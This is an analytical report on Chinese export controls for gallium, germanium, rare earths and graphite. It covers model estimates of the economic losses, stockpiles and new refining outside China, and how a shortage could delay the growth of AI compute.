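Under the USGS assumptions, production lines that use gallium lose 39.5 percent of their output. The semiconductor industry's $1.4 billion loss implies that those lines add only about $3.6 billion a year to an economy of more than $20 trillion. A finance ministry could reasonably ignore a loss of 0.013 percent of GDP, but a company that needed lasers from those lines could not ignore the drop in output.

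### The forecast and the actual prices

Gallium prices rose much further than the model predicted, even though China never stopped its exports completely. The USGS formula gives a price rise of 80 or 90 percent for the 66 percent fall in China's exports of gallium metal, but the European price rose by as much as 365 percent. By September 2026 gallium cost more than seven times its price before the controls.

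The idle plants explain much of the error. The model included nearly 80 tonnes of added production outside China within a year, although USGS warned that it was unclear whether the capacity was immediately available. In 2025, two years after the controls began, producers outside China made about nine tonnes of primary gallium, slightly less than in 2022. With no extra production, the same formula gives a price more than 35 times its original level after a complete cut-off. Scrap, rerouted metal and continued Chinese shipments probably kept the actual price well below that.

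The germanium forecast was also too low. If stocks could cover 58 percent of China's exports, the 60 percent fall in those exports should have barely moved the price in the first year. Instead, germanium came to cost about twice as much outside China as inside it. Stocks help only if their owners sell, and some holders of rare earths refused to in 2011. The model also covers only one year, while the controls have lasted more than three.

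A forecast can underestimate price and still overestimate lost output. No maker of lasers or power converters is known to have cut production by anything close to 40 percent. Users seem to have found more gallium, and paid far more for it, than expected.

### Heavy rare earths, one at a time

USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) extended the approach to 84 mineral commodities and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, one country stops all its net exports of one mineral to the United States for a year and prevents other countries from passing the material on, including inside magnets, much as China's Announcement No. 61 would have done for some goods. USGS weighted each loss by its probability, but set the probability at 100 percent for minerals that China had already restricted, so the figures below are full losses.

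| Mineral | Loss of US GDP ($ million) | Part in semiconductors ($ million) | Industry that loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarium | 4,498 | 26 | Guided missiles and spacecraft |
| Lutetium | 2,059 | 608 | Oil refining |
| Terbium | 1,809 | 245 | Lamps |
| Dysprosium | 1,624 | 8 | Audio and video equipment |
| Gallium | 1,419 | 1,346 | Semiconductors |
| Germanium | 814 | 293 | Semiconductors |
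| Gadolinium | 758 | 3 | Lamps |
| Yttrium | 295 | 2 | Lamps |
| Synthetic graphite | 100 | 0 | Carbon and graphite products |
| Natural graphite | 34 | 0 | Carbon and graphite products |

The two largest figures, for samarium and lutetium, depend on a price cap. When almost all supply disappears and demand hardly responds to price, the formula produces absurdly high prices. USGS therefore capped each price at the level that would wipe out the income of the industries that use the mineral.

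The new gallium estimate is less than half the 2024 one, but the loss in semiconductors barely changed, falling from $1.44 billion to $1.35 billion. Almost all the difference is in other industries, whose combined loss fell from about $1.7 billion to less than $0.1 billion. USGS had changed the scenario, the data and how it separates chips that contain gallium from those that don't. The direct loss therefore looks fairly robust, while the estimated spread to other industries depends heavily on the model's design.

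The yttrium result is a poor guide to chipmaking. In the model, most of the loss falls on lamps, which use yttrium in light-emitting coatings, and only $2 million falls on semiconductors. The model evidently omits the yttria linings that chip plants must keep replacing in their etching chambers. Plants buy these linings as parts, so an input-output table that tracks the raw material can easily miss them.

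### All rare earths at once

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has simulated a much broader shortage. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026) models a lasting 80 percent cut in the supply of all rare-earth oxides, metals, compounds and magnets to each of six countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and India. The paper describes the cut as a stress test, not a forecast.

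They first added up the value of all output that relies on rare earths to any extent. A $100,000 truck with a rare-earth catalyst counts for the full $100,000. On this measure, $155 billion of US value added, or 0.8 percent of GDP, was at risk in 2017. Larger exposure figures often use a similar method. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* cites an IEA estimate that China's controls could affect $3 trillion of activity in the United States and Europe. Such totals don't measure how much of this output would stop in a cut-off.

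The simulation allows for substitution and for the effects on suppliers and customers. In the short-run case, the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs is 0.015, so factories can hardly adjust. GDP falls by 1.8 percent in Japan, 1.5 percent in the United States and 1.2 percent in Germany. US car output falls by 9 percent, and 18 other US industries shrink.

With an elasticity of 0.8, close to what Alfaro and colleagues estimated for transport equipment over several years, the average GDP loss is 0.006 percent and US car output falls by 0.07 percent. Bogmans and colleagues found that the elasticity between rare earths and other materials accounts for about 97 percent of the difference between the two cases. The model is therefore good evidence that a short cut-off could do far more harm per month than a long one to which industry has adapted. It is much weaker evidence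 of how large the harm would be, because nobody has directly measured the short-run elasticity for rare earths.

The estimated short-run losses could also be too small given the model's assumptions. According to the IMF's technical annex *The Economics of Rare Earths* (2026), the economists solved the model with a first-order approximation, which works best for small changes. Rare earths make up about 0.046 percent of the car industry's purchases of materials and parts. With that share and an elasticity of 0.015, the production function used earlier implies that a factory losing 80 percent of its rare earths would lose more than three-quarters of its output. About 47 percent of the car industry's output relies on rare earths, so the whole industry could lose more than a third of its output rather than 9 percent.

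The US loss of 1.5 percent of GDP is far larger than any in the USGS scenarios. Bogmans and colleagues emphasise that they cut all the rare earths together, but the USGS losses for all the rare earths add up to only about $12 billion, or 0.045 percent of GDP. USGS warns against treating this sum as the effect of a joint cut-off, because the industries and minerals involved would interact. Even so, the gap is so wide that much of it probably comes from other assumptions. USGS let American buyers draw on all the output of other countries, whereas the IMF removed 80 percent of supply regardless of source.

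### The price of more refining outside China

IMF economists also estimated what it would cost to reduce the risk. In *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals*, Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues (2026) examined how the United States could raise its self-sufficiency in refined rare earths from 10 to 25 percent by 2035. Self-sufficiency here means the share of US use that does not come from China, so it includes imports from other countries.

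If the United States acted alone, subsidies for new plants would cost about $1.2 billion by 2035, or 141 percent of the yearly US rare-earth market. If all importing countries subsidised refining, the cost to the United States would fall to roughly $0.8 billion, or 96 percent of that market, partly because other governments would pay for plants that also supply American buyers.

*Market Developments and the Economics of Rare Earths*, an IMF paper by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), estimates that the required subsidy is 77.2 percent of the investment. The alternative, a guaranteed price 2.4 times the market price, would cost more because existing producers would receive it too. Each new refinery makes the next less profitable by pushing down prices in an already well-supplied market. A target of 50 percent would require subsidies of about 90 percent.

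The economists compare this spending to an insurance premium, which is worth paying if it is less than the expected damage it prevents. In a $30 trillion economy, a 1.5 percent loss is $450 billion. Spending $1.2 billion would pay off if it had even a 1 percent chance of avoiding a third of that loss. With the high elasticity, the loss is only about $2 billion, and the same spending looks like poor value. The case for subsidies therefore depends on the danger of a sudden cut-off that leaves factories no time to adapt.

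This model also treats refined rare earths as a single product. The United States could reach 25 percent by refining neodymium and cerium while still buying almost all its dysprosium and yttrium from China. The estimated cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of protecting chipmaking.

### AI hardware in the models

None of these models treats AI data centres as a separate sector. The US tables spread them across computers, chips, construction and data services, and use figures from 2017 to 2023, before much of the recent AI building boom. The IMF simulation merges the 405 US industries into 50, so AI accelerators are in the same industry as televisions and medical scanners. It treats less than 5 percent of that industry's output as reliant on rare earths. The published list of industries that use rare earths leaves out makers of chipmaking machines, even though those machines contain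 rare-earth magnets.

Input-output models also represent missing parts poorly. They group all semiconductors into one product, so in the USGS model a computer maker that loses its supply of gallium arsenide lasers has slightly fewer semiconductors of every kind. Suppose optical modules make up 5 percent of an AI cluster's cost and a gallium shortage halves their supply. Counting only the missing modules gives a loss of 2.5 percent of the cluster's value. But if the operator cannot connect half its accelerators, it may lose up to half its capacity for training large models until the modules arrive.

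The model can also overstate the shortage that AI hardware makers would face. USGS assumes that US supply falls by the same proportion as supply in every other country outside China, so the model leaves out these makers' ability to outbid other buyers. None of the simulations includes a licence refusal aimed at them by name, either.

The most serious gap is geographical. Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, and their memory comes largely from South Korea. USGS counts only American output, not foreign-made devices that a shortage might keep off the market. The IMF simulation includes Japan but neither Taiwan nor South Korea. It also assumes that industries such as car making produce only for their home market, so in the simulation a shortage at a Japanese maker of chamber parts could not slow a chip plant in Taiwan.

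GDP would be a poor measure of such a loss even if the models included those countries. If an American company cannot buy $1 billion of Taiwanese accelerators, US investment and US imports both fall by $1 billion. GDP counts investment and subtracts imports, so it does not change at first, even though the company has lost all the compute it had planned to install.

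## Stockpiles and new supply

Idle gallium plants outside China did not restart after the 2023 controls, so buyers have probably drawn partly on their stockpiles. The harm from a longer or deeper cut in supply depends on whether stockpiles last until new refineries open. There is little evidence on the size of stockpiles because most governments and companies that hold them keep the figures secret.

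### How long a stock lasts

Months of cover are the stock divided by the gap between what users consume each month and what still arrives:

months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly arrivals)

Suppose a factory uses 100 kilograms of a material a month and has 600 kilograms in store. If deliveries stop, the stock lasts six months. If 50 kilograms a month still arrive, the factory draws only 50 kilograms a month from its stock, which then lasts 12 months. If the factory also cuts its use by a fifth, to 80 kilograms a month, it draws 30 kilograms a month and the stock lasts 20 months.

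With no deliveries, the same one-fifth cut in use would have added only a month and a half. Leaks and savings therefore extend the stockpile much more together than separately, and the stock never runs out once deliveries match use. This makes a partial embargo far weaker than a complete one.

Japan's yttrium imports in the first nine months of 2026 were about 30 percent of their year-earlier level. If Japan had started the year with 180 days' (5.9 months') normal use in store and its factories had not cut their use, the stock would have had to cover the other 70 percent of demand and would have lasted roughly 8.5 months, until mid-September. Officials warned in October that yttrium would run out within months, which is consistent with a large reserve that factories had stretched by using less. Japan's 2025 imports may also have included purchases for stock, in which case the 2026 imports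 met more than 30 percent of normal use and the reserve would have lasted longer.

### Reserves in Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea, which make much of the world's memory and many of the parts for its chip plants, keep reserves for civilian industry. *Five Key Decisions to Revitalize US Critical Mineral Stockpiles* (Moerenhout, Vazir and Patrahau, 2025) puts Japan's old goal at about 60 days of consumption, with 42 in the state reserve and 18 in private hands. In 2020 Japan raised the goal for the state reserve alone to about 60 days, and to as much as 180 for materials at high geopolitical risk. South Korea's goal was 54 days in 2022 and is due to reach 100 by 2031, with more than 180 for some materials, including rare earths.

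The table shows how many months of use these goals would cover. It also includes the gallium that American users held at the end of 2025, which Schnebele puts at 3,400 kilograms against reported use of 19,000 kilograms a year.

| Stock or goal | Months if nothing arrives | If half of normal need arrives | If half arrives and use falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gallium users, actual stock | 2.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
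| South Korea, 54 days | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Japan, 60 days | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| South Korea, 100 days | 3.3 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Japan and South Korea, 180 days | 5.9 | 11.8 | 19.7 |

The Japanese and Korean figures are goals, and neither government publishes much about how much of each material it holds. Japan's 18 private days include the working stock that companies would keep anyway, and companies do not have to report it. Korean firms may also have to wait for the government to release its stocks. The government has been cutting the maximum wait from 60 days to 30, and an emergency route takes up to eight days, so a plant with only a week's supply could still stop while it waited.

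The figure for American gallium stocks may be too low. The United States imported 25,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, more than double the previous year's imports and 6,000 kilograms more than reported use, yet users' stocks did not change. The excess may have gone to traders, the government, unreported users or buyers abroad. If all of it was stored, it would add nearly four months of supply at the reported rate of use.

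### The US defence stockpile

The National Defense Stockpile is the main American government reserve of critical minerals, but chipmakers cannot count on it. Its managers plan for war, and their mandate excludes protecting private industry from supply shocks. When the Cold War ended, the Defense Department judged that more than 99 percent of the stockpile was unneeded, and Congress authorised its sale. In March 2023 the remaining material was worth $912 million, about 2 percent of the stockpile's 1952 value, adjusted for inflation.

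The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials* estimates that in 2023 the stockpile could cover less than half of the military shortfall in a national emergency and less than a tenth of the essential civilian shortfall. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the number of materials in shortfall rose from 37 to 99 between fiscal years 2019 and 2023. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) reports that in 2025 Congress added $2 billion and the Defense Department announced plans to buy up to $1 billion of materials.

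The public record on the four materials comes mostly from purchase and sales plans, which set upper limits but do not show what the government bought.

| Material | What the government has published |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Nothing on current holdings |
| Germanium | Holds metal, wafers and scrap; no stock changes since 2023; possible sales of up to 5 tonnes in fiscal 2025 |
| Rare earths | Possible fiscal 2025 purchases of 300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, 450 of neodymium magnet block, 60 of samarium-cobalt alloy and 1,100 of lanthanum |
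| Natural graphite | No stock |

Tolcin and Johnston both note that the government did not release a plan for fiscal 2026. The 2025 plan looks small beside ordinary trade, since its 450 tonnes of magnet block are less than the 512 tonnes of magnets that China sent to the United States in August 2026 alone. The plan also allowed officials to sell germanium in the same fiscal year that China banned germanium exports to the United States. The graphite entry from USGS (2026) may change, since the Defense Department asked suppliers about graphite in 2025.

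### Project Vault

In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve for civilian manufacturers. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export lender, approved a loan of up to $10 billion, and private investors are to add about $2 billion. CSIS's *Project Vault* describes it as a kind of insurance. A manufacturer commits to a quantity and grade, pays a fee plus storage and interest, and can withdraw the material under market conditions agreed in advance. It may also use and replace some each year so that old stock does not spoil.

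EXIM's press release (2026) named Western Digital, which makes hard disks, and GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, among the likely participants. Vault could therefore protect some of the storage and power supply of American data centres. The release named no AI chip makers, and the scheme starts with American manufacturers, whereas most leading accelerators come from Taiwan.

Vault was still getting started in the autumn. In September, Baskaran (2026) reported in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* that the trading companies Glencore and Mercuria were committing $1 billion to buy and store minerals for it. In October, Jamasmie (2026) reported in *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* that $1 billion in loans was on the way. Neither sum indicates how much gallium or yttrium Vault will hold.

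Supply, rather than money, will probably limit stockpiles of such metals. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* cites an estimate that 60 days' supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, about 40 percent of Vault's budget. A year of reported US gallium use would cost only $40 million at the September 2026 price of $2,100 a kilogram. Even China's net exports in 2022, which USGS put at 159 tonnes, would cost about $330 million. But other countries produce so little primary gallium that Vault would have to buy from China or compete for metal with the manufacturers it is meant to protect.

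MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the US aerospace industry association. EXIM replied that Vault would be a "shock absorber" and not a competitor. That depends on when Vault buys, because buying in a calm market adds a little to demand and later relieves a shortage, but buying during a shortage makes it worse. Vault also faces a legal deadline, since EXIM's authorisation runs only to 31 December 2026. Congress was still debating a renewal in the spring, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

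### Why companies hold too little

Chipmakers' accounts usually give one value for all raw materials, so outsiders cannot work out how many months of yttria or gallium a company such as TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix has. Companies' public statements are not much more precise. When China announced its gallium and germanium export licences in July 2023, TSMC said it expected no direct impact on production. After Announcement No. 61 in October 2025, ASML indicated that it was well prepared for the next few months. Either statement could reflect a large stock or a small need for the materials.

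A chipmaker could easily afford years' worth of yttria, but it usually buys finished chamber parts. Coating makers buy the powder, and yttria is a much larger expense for them. A coating maker that stockpiled yttria at November 2026 prices would pay 125 to 185 times the Chinese price, and would lose nearly all of that money if Chinese exports resumed. Its stock would also protect customers who had not paid for it. Chipmakers could solve this by paying suppliers to hold more, but they would first have to find out which of their suppliers' suppliers was short.

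Holding stock ties up money that a company could use elsewhere. According to CSIS, Vault appeals to manufacturers because they can sign forward commitments without putting the stock on their own balance sheets. In Kitco's *US Project Vault aims to close first funding tranche soon, official says* (2026), EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, blames a lack of capital and of large, creditworthy buyers. The Center on Global Energy Policy points out that smaller companies are the most exposed and the least able to pay Vault's fees.

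The Breakthrough Institute's *Taking Inventory of Critical Mineral Stockpiling* concludes that most materials would keep for years with ordinary industrial precautions, apart from a few such as highly reactive neodymium-boron alloys. The form in which a material is stored matters more than its shelf life. Moerenhout and colleagues advise the United States to store refined products, since it lacks the plants to process ore in a crisis. Even a refined oxide may not be enough for chip tools, because a chip plant needs finished parts that it has already tested.

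### China's own stocks

China's state reserve buys from domestic producers when prices are low and sells when they are high. During the financial crisis, in December 2008 and January 2009, it bought 590,000 tonnes of aluminium and 159,000 tonnes of zinc, and the city of Ganzhou bought tungsten and rare earths. Moerenhout and colleagues found very little public information on what the reserve holds now. They report that in late 2014 the reserve built storage in Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, for more than 40,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides, over 10 percent of world consumption, but the amount stored there is unknown. Many Chinese producers are state-owned, so the government can probably draw on their working stocks too.

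An exporting country can prolong an embargo by buying for its reserve what producers can no longer sell abroad. At the Chinese price of about $247 a kilogram, buying a year's net exports of gallium, 159 tonnes, would cost China only about $39 million. Lost gallium sales are therefore very unlikely to force Beijing to end an embargo, though retaliation might.

The reserve can also hurt competitors by pushing prices down. When it announced sales of copper, aluminium and zinc in 2021, world prices for all three fell. The rare-earth market is much smaller, and a well-timed release could lower the prices a new refinery abroad would receive.

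### Gallium and germanium plants

The quickest way to get new gallium is to add recovery equipment to an operating alumina refinery. Schnebele lists projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The American aluminium company Alcoa and its partners announced one at the Wagerup refinery in Western Australia in 2025, with planned output of 100 tonnes a year. The Greek company Metlen plans 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Together these two projects would replace about 94 percent of China's 159 tonnes of net exports, if they reached full output and demand had not grown.

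Announced capacity does not reliably predict output. The idle plants that failed to restart had an estimated 100 tonnes of capacity in 2025. Either they are in worse condition than the estimate implies, or their owners do not expect gallium prices to stay high. American efforts are at an earlier stage, and the United States has not recovered primary gallium since 1987. The Energy Department has offered up to $6 million for research into gallium recovery, and the Pentagon has granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

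The price of a byproduct such as germanium can matter little to a mine. A mine in Tennessee that supplied germanium-bearing zinc concentrate to a smelter in nearby Clarksville suspended operations in November 2023, three months after China's licensing began. The average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, but the mine, whose income came mainly from zinc, was still shut in early 2026, according to Tolcin. Before the closure, the smelter made only an intermediate product that refiners abroad had to finish. The South Korean company Korea Zinc announced in December 2025 that it would build a new smelter at the site and start production in 2029.

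Refiners outside China made up part of the loss. US imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes, but imports of germanium dioxide, which in recent years came mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose by 55 percent to 17 tonnes. Total imports fell by a quarter, while China's ban was in force for almost the whole year. Tolcin attributes the rise in dioxide imports to buyers trying to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods, so the increase may not last.

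### Rare earths and magnets

Rare-earth separation outside China is growing faster. US output of separated compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 4,300 in 2024 and about 8,900 in 2025, according to Johnston. Most of this growth was in light rare earths. Lynas, the Australian company that Japan supported after 2010, produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025 and its first terbium a month later.

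The largest American commitment is to MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of its preferred stock. Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) puts the stake at 15 percent, enough to make the government the largest shareholder. A filing by MP Materials (2025) supports that figure. It registered up to 24,521,672 shares for possible resale by the Pentagon, about 15 percent of the company's roughly 163 million shares. The registered shares cover both the preferred stock and a warrant to buy more.

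The Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* describes plans to raise MP's magnet capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. An existing plant in Texas would make 3,000 tonnes and a new one, which MP expects to open in 2028, would make the rest. China exported 5,238 tonnes of magnets in March 2026, according to S&P Global. At that rate, the two plants would make in a year what China exports in about two months. That would be plenty for the lithography machines and disk drives in AI supply chains, but car makers and the armed forces want the same magnets. From 1 January 2027, US law bars Chinese rare-earth magnets from military equipment, and the aerospace association expects its members to need waivers because few suppliers outside China make the specialised types.

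Dysprosium, terbium and yttrium are harder to replace. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists a $150 million Pentagon loan to help MP separate heavy rare earths, in addition to the share purchase. But Mountain Pass ore contains mostly light elements, so a heavy separation plant there also needs feedstock from elsewhere. The government has provided $1.4 billion to USA Rare Earth for the Round Top deposit in Texas, which is richer in heavy elements but is not yet a mine.

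### Graphite

US plants made 319,000 tonnes of synthetic graphite in 2022, according to Stewart's *Graphite*. That would be enough for about 80 gigawatts of four-hour batteries if it were battery-grade, but most of it goes into products such as electrodes for steel furnaces. China dominates battery-grade synthetic graphite about as fully as it does processed natural graphite, so replacing mined graphite with synthetic would not end dependence on China.

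US imports of battery anode material rose to 43,400 tonnes in the first eight months of 2025, from 28,100 a year earlier. Syrah Resources, an Australian company, built a plant in Louisiana to make 11,250 tonnes a year from natural graphite, equal to about two months of those imports. The plant was already built when Syrah's main customer, Tesla, gave notice in July 2025 that Syrah was in default because its samples did not meet the specification.

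### Why new refineries fail

A new refinery has to survive a price that China can lower as well as raise. Suppose a gallium plant needs $600 a kilogram to cover its costs, including its investment. With controls in place the price is $2,100, and without them it might be $275. The plant would break even on average if the chance of the controls lasting were only

(600 − 275) ÷ (2,100 − 275) ≈ 18%

Many investors would accept those odds, but a bank would not. A lender earns the same interest whether the price is $2,100 or $600 but loses its money at $275, so it judges the plant by the low price. The high price would also fall if much new output reached the market, since a single 100-tonne plant would supply well over half of the metal that the rest of the world used to buy from China.

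A price floor removes the low case. The Pentagon has guaranteed MP $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price m is lower, the government pays

110 − m

on each kilogram. At the 2025 average of $69 for the oxide, it would pay $41. Magnets are about 30 percent rare earth, so 10,000 tonnes of them would contain roughly 3,000 tonnes, and the guarantee would cost about $120 million a year. IMF economists found that subsidising investment would cost less than a guaranteed price that also went to existing producers, but a floor for one company avoids much of that expense. It also leaves every other producer exposed.

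The MP price floor covers the wrong elements for chipmaking. It applies to neodymium and praseodymium, which China never put on its licensing lists as separate materials, but not to dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, which were listed. High prices protect producers of those three for now, but the floor would not protect them if prices fell.

A reserve can give a refinery the same protection by promising to buy its output, and Jovanovic has said Vault should support such long-term commitments. The Center on Global Energy Policy doubts that Vault can do this while filling its warehouses quickly. Quick purchases must come largely from China and do not help a plant in Louisiana or Australia. Supporting such a plant would cost more and take longer.

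### Allied schemes and the truce

Governments have also tried to set price floors together. In February 2026 the United States launched FORGE, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement, to replace an earlier minerals partnership. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) reports that Washington has proposed a reference price for each mineral at each stage of production, with adjustable tariffs to stop imports from undercutting it. More than $30 billion in US loans, financing commitments and bilateral agreements supports the plan.

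Buyers would pay for the price floor under FORGE's tariffs, whereas taxpayers pay for MP's. AI hardware makers would hardly notice, because the materials are such a small part of their costs. A maker of electric motors would notice, and might move outside the zone to get cheaper magnets, as some Japanese firms moved to China after 2010. To prevent that, the members would have to tax imported motors as well as magnets. They would also have to recognise Chinese metal that had passed through a third country, which customs services have found difficult.

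Other schemes impose fewer obligations. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025 whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and Australia, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres but does not commit anyone to a price or a tonnage. The G7 countries adopted a Critical Minerals Action Plan in June 2025 and later formed an alliance to finance projects. Neither Pax Silica nor the G7 measures protect a refinery from a fall in price, but both can help by bringing buyers and refiners together. A chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea may benefit more from that than from a reserve in the United States.

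Some mining analysts fear that the truce between Washington and Beijing will undo this work by lowering prices. Chris Berry, a supply-chain consultant, told S&P Global that looser Chinese controls would raise doubts about the economics of mines and factories outside China. Nick Trickett, an S&P Global analyst, thought looser controls would hurt American projects but not stop them, as long as the price floors and government compensation stayed in place.

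Prices since the truce support this fear only for some products. Magnet exports recovered, so a new magnet factory faces cheap Chinese competition. But in April 2026, nearly six months into the truce, dysprosium oxide cost $2,000 a kilogram in North America, ten times the Chinese price, and by the autumn the ratio had risen to about 20. So far, the possibility of cheap Chinese supply has hurt refiners of heavy rare earths more than the supply itself, because lenders have to allow for that possibility whether or not the supply arrives.

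A real reopening of exports would also be the best time to build reserves. Japan imported about 980 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2025. At November 2026 prices, that amount would cost about $9 million in China and more than $1.1 billion in Europe.

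## How long a shortage would delay AI compute

Chipmakers may lose output after stockpiles run out and before new refineries end the shortage. This loss is easiest to judge as a delay, meaning how much later the world reaches a given amount of AI compute than it would have without the shortage.

### Turning lost output into a delay

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It is reasonable to assume that the total stock of installed chips grows at the same rate, since Epoch AI also estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

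Now suppose a shortage stops all production of AI chips for six months. If the stock was 1 at the start, it would normally have grown to 2.5^0.5, or about 1.58, by the end. Instead it is still 1, so AI compute is six months behind when production restarts.

The delay after that depends on how production recovers. If output jumps straight back to its old trend, producers never make up the missing 0.58, but it becomes a smaller share of the growing stock. A year after the restart, the stock would have been 1.58 × 2.5 = 3.95 without the halt, and is instead 3.95 − 0.58 = 3.37. On the old trend it would have reached 3.37 about two months earlier, so AI compute is about two months behind.

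To generalise, let g be the yearly growth factor, h the length of the cut in years, c the share of output lost and t the number of years since production restarted. The delay D, in years, is

D = ln[g^(h+t) ÷ (g^(h+t) − c × (g^h − 1))] ÷ ln g

If the shortage also stopped chipmakers from expanding, output restarts at its old level and grows from there. The stock then reaches every later level six months late and never catches up. For a partial cut, assume that chipmakers who lose a share c of their output also expand more slowly by the same share. The delay is then permanent:

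D = c × h

The table applies both formulas to a six-month cut.

| Six-month cut | Delay at restart | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output lost, then back to the old trend | 6 months | 2.1 months | 0.8 months |
| All output lost, and expansion stops too | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half of output lost, then back to the old trend | 2.7 months | 1 month | 0.4 months |
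| Half of output lost, and expansion slows by half | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Returning to the old trend is a demanding assumption. Factories would have to restart with 58 percent more output than when they stopped after a six-month halt, and with 2.5 times as much after a year's halt. That could happen only if companies kept building plants and installing machines throughout the halt, and such projects take a long time even in normal conditions. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand its output of substrates, the boards on which chips are mounted. Production is due to start in the second half of 2027 and to reach the full increase in the third quarter of 2028.

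The better formula depends on which material is short. A yttria shortage cuts output while expansion continues, so the first formula fits it better. The second fits a magnet shortage better because that shortage slows expansion. A laser shortage might do the least lasting damage, because operators could install the backlog of accelerators once laser makers caught up.

Some growth in computing power also comes from better designs, which engineers can keep improving during a halt. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, Google's accelerator, rose about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power. By that measure, extra units account for about 72 percent of the growth. If only that part stopped during a six-month halt, the lasting delay would be about 4.3 months. One quarter from one company is weak evidence for the split, but the true delay probably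 lies between the results of the two formulas.

The delay also depends on how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a six-month halt followed by a return to trend would leave a delay of only 1.5 months a year later. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be 3.9 months, because new chips would take longer to outweigh the missing ones. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

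### What the arithmetic leaves out

In both formulas, h is how long chip output stays reduced, which can be much shorter than the embargo. If plants and their suppliers hold four months of stock, a six-month embargo causes a two-month halt, plus whatever time the plants need to restart. Chips take months to make, so the gap would reach data centres later than factories.

Chips already in use keep working through a halt. Old ones wear out, but when the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6 percent of it. Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running in a shortage. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in 2026 that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, had risen about 30 percent since November because customers could not get newer models.

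Developers of leading models could also take over chips that others now use. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier companies. If frontier companies used 30 percent of the stock, they would need about 47 percent to stay on trend through a six-month halt. They would have to outbid other users, but that is far easier than making new chips. A halt in chip production could therefore slow ordinary AI services more than the training of the strongest models.

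Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Suppose algorithms triple what a given chip can achieve each year while the number of chips grows as before. Their combined effect then grows 7.5-fold a year, and a six-month halt in new chips sets it back by only 2.7 months. The real delay would be somewhat longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's best, so ordinary users would keep getting better models even during a shortage.

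Chipmakers could also keep making older designs. Rubin relies partly on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. If a shortage stopped Rubin but TSMC could still make the previous generation, and those older chips provided 40 percent as much compute, the shortage would cut new compute by 60 percent instead of halting it. If output returned to trend after the restart, AI compute would be 3.3 months behind at the restart and 1.2 months behind a year later.

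### Which limit binds in late 2026

These delays occur only if the missing material is what limits production. If something else is scarcer, a modest shortage may have no effect. Suppose there is enough memory for 100 accelerators and enough gallium for 130. Losing a fifth of the gallium leaves enough for 104, so chipmakers still produce 100. Output falls only if the gallium loss exceeds about 23 percent.

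The tightest limit on AI compute has changed several times in recent years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, found that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production was becoming the tightest in 2026. Within chip production, advanced packaging was the first bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). High-bandwidth memory then replaced it, and Epoch AI expected that shortage to continue through 2027.

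Reports from autumn 2026 agree that memory is very scarce. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, South Korea's SK Hynix, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its output was effectively sold out through 2029. It expects the shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits from talk of scarcity, but its accounts support the claim. Its operating margin reached 80 percent, and long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

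Memory is in short supply, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC also could not meet demand for its two most advanced processes or for advanced packaging. Power shortages still delay individual sites, but SK Hynix's finance chief said that the power capacity cloud companies had secured was growing by more than 100 percent a year. The supply of chips is growing about as fast, so power is less likely than memory to limit the overall growth of AI compute.

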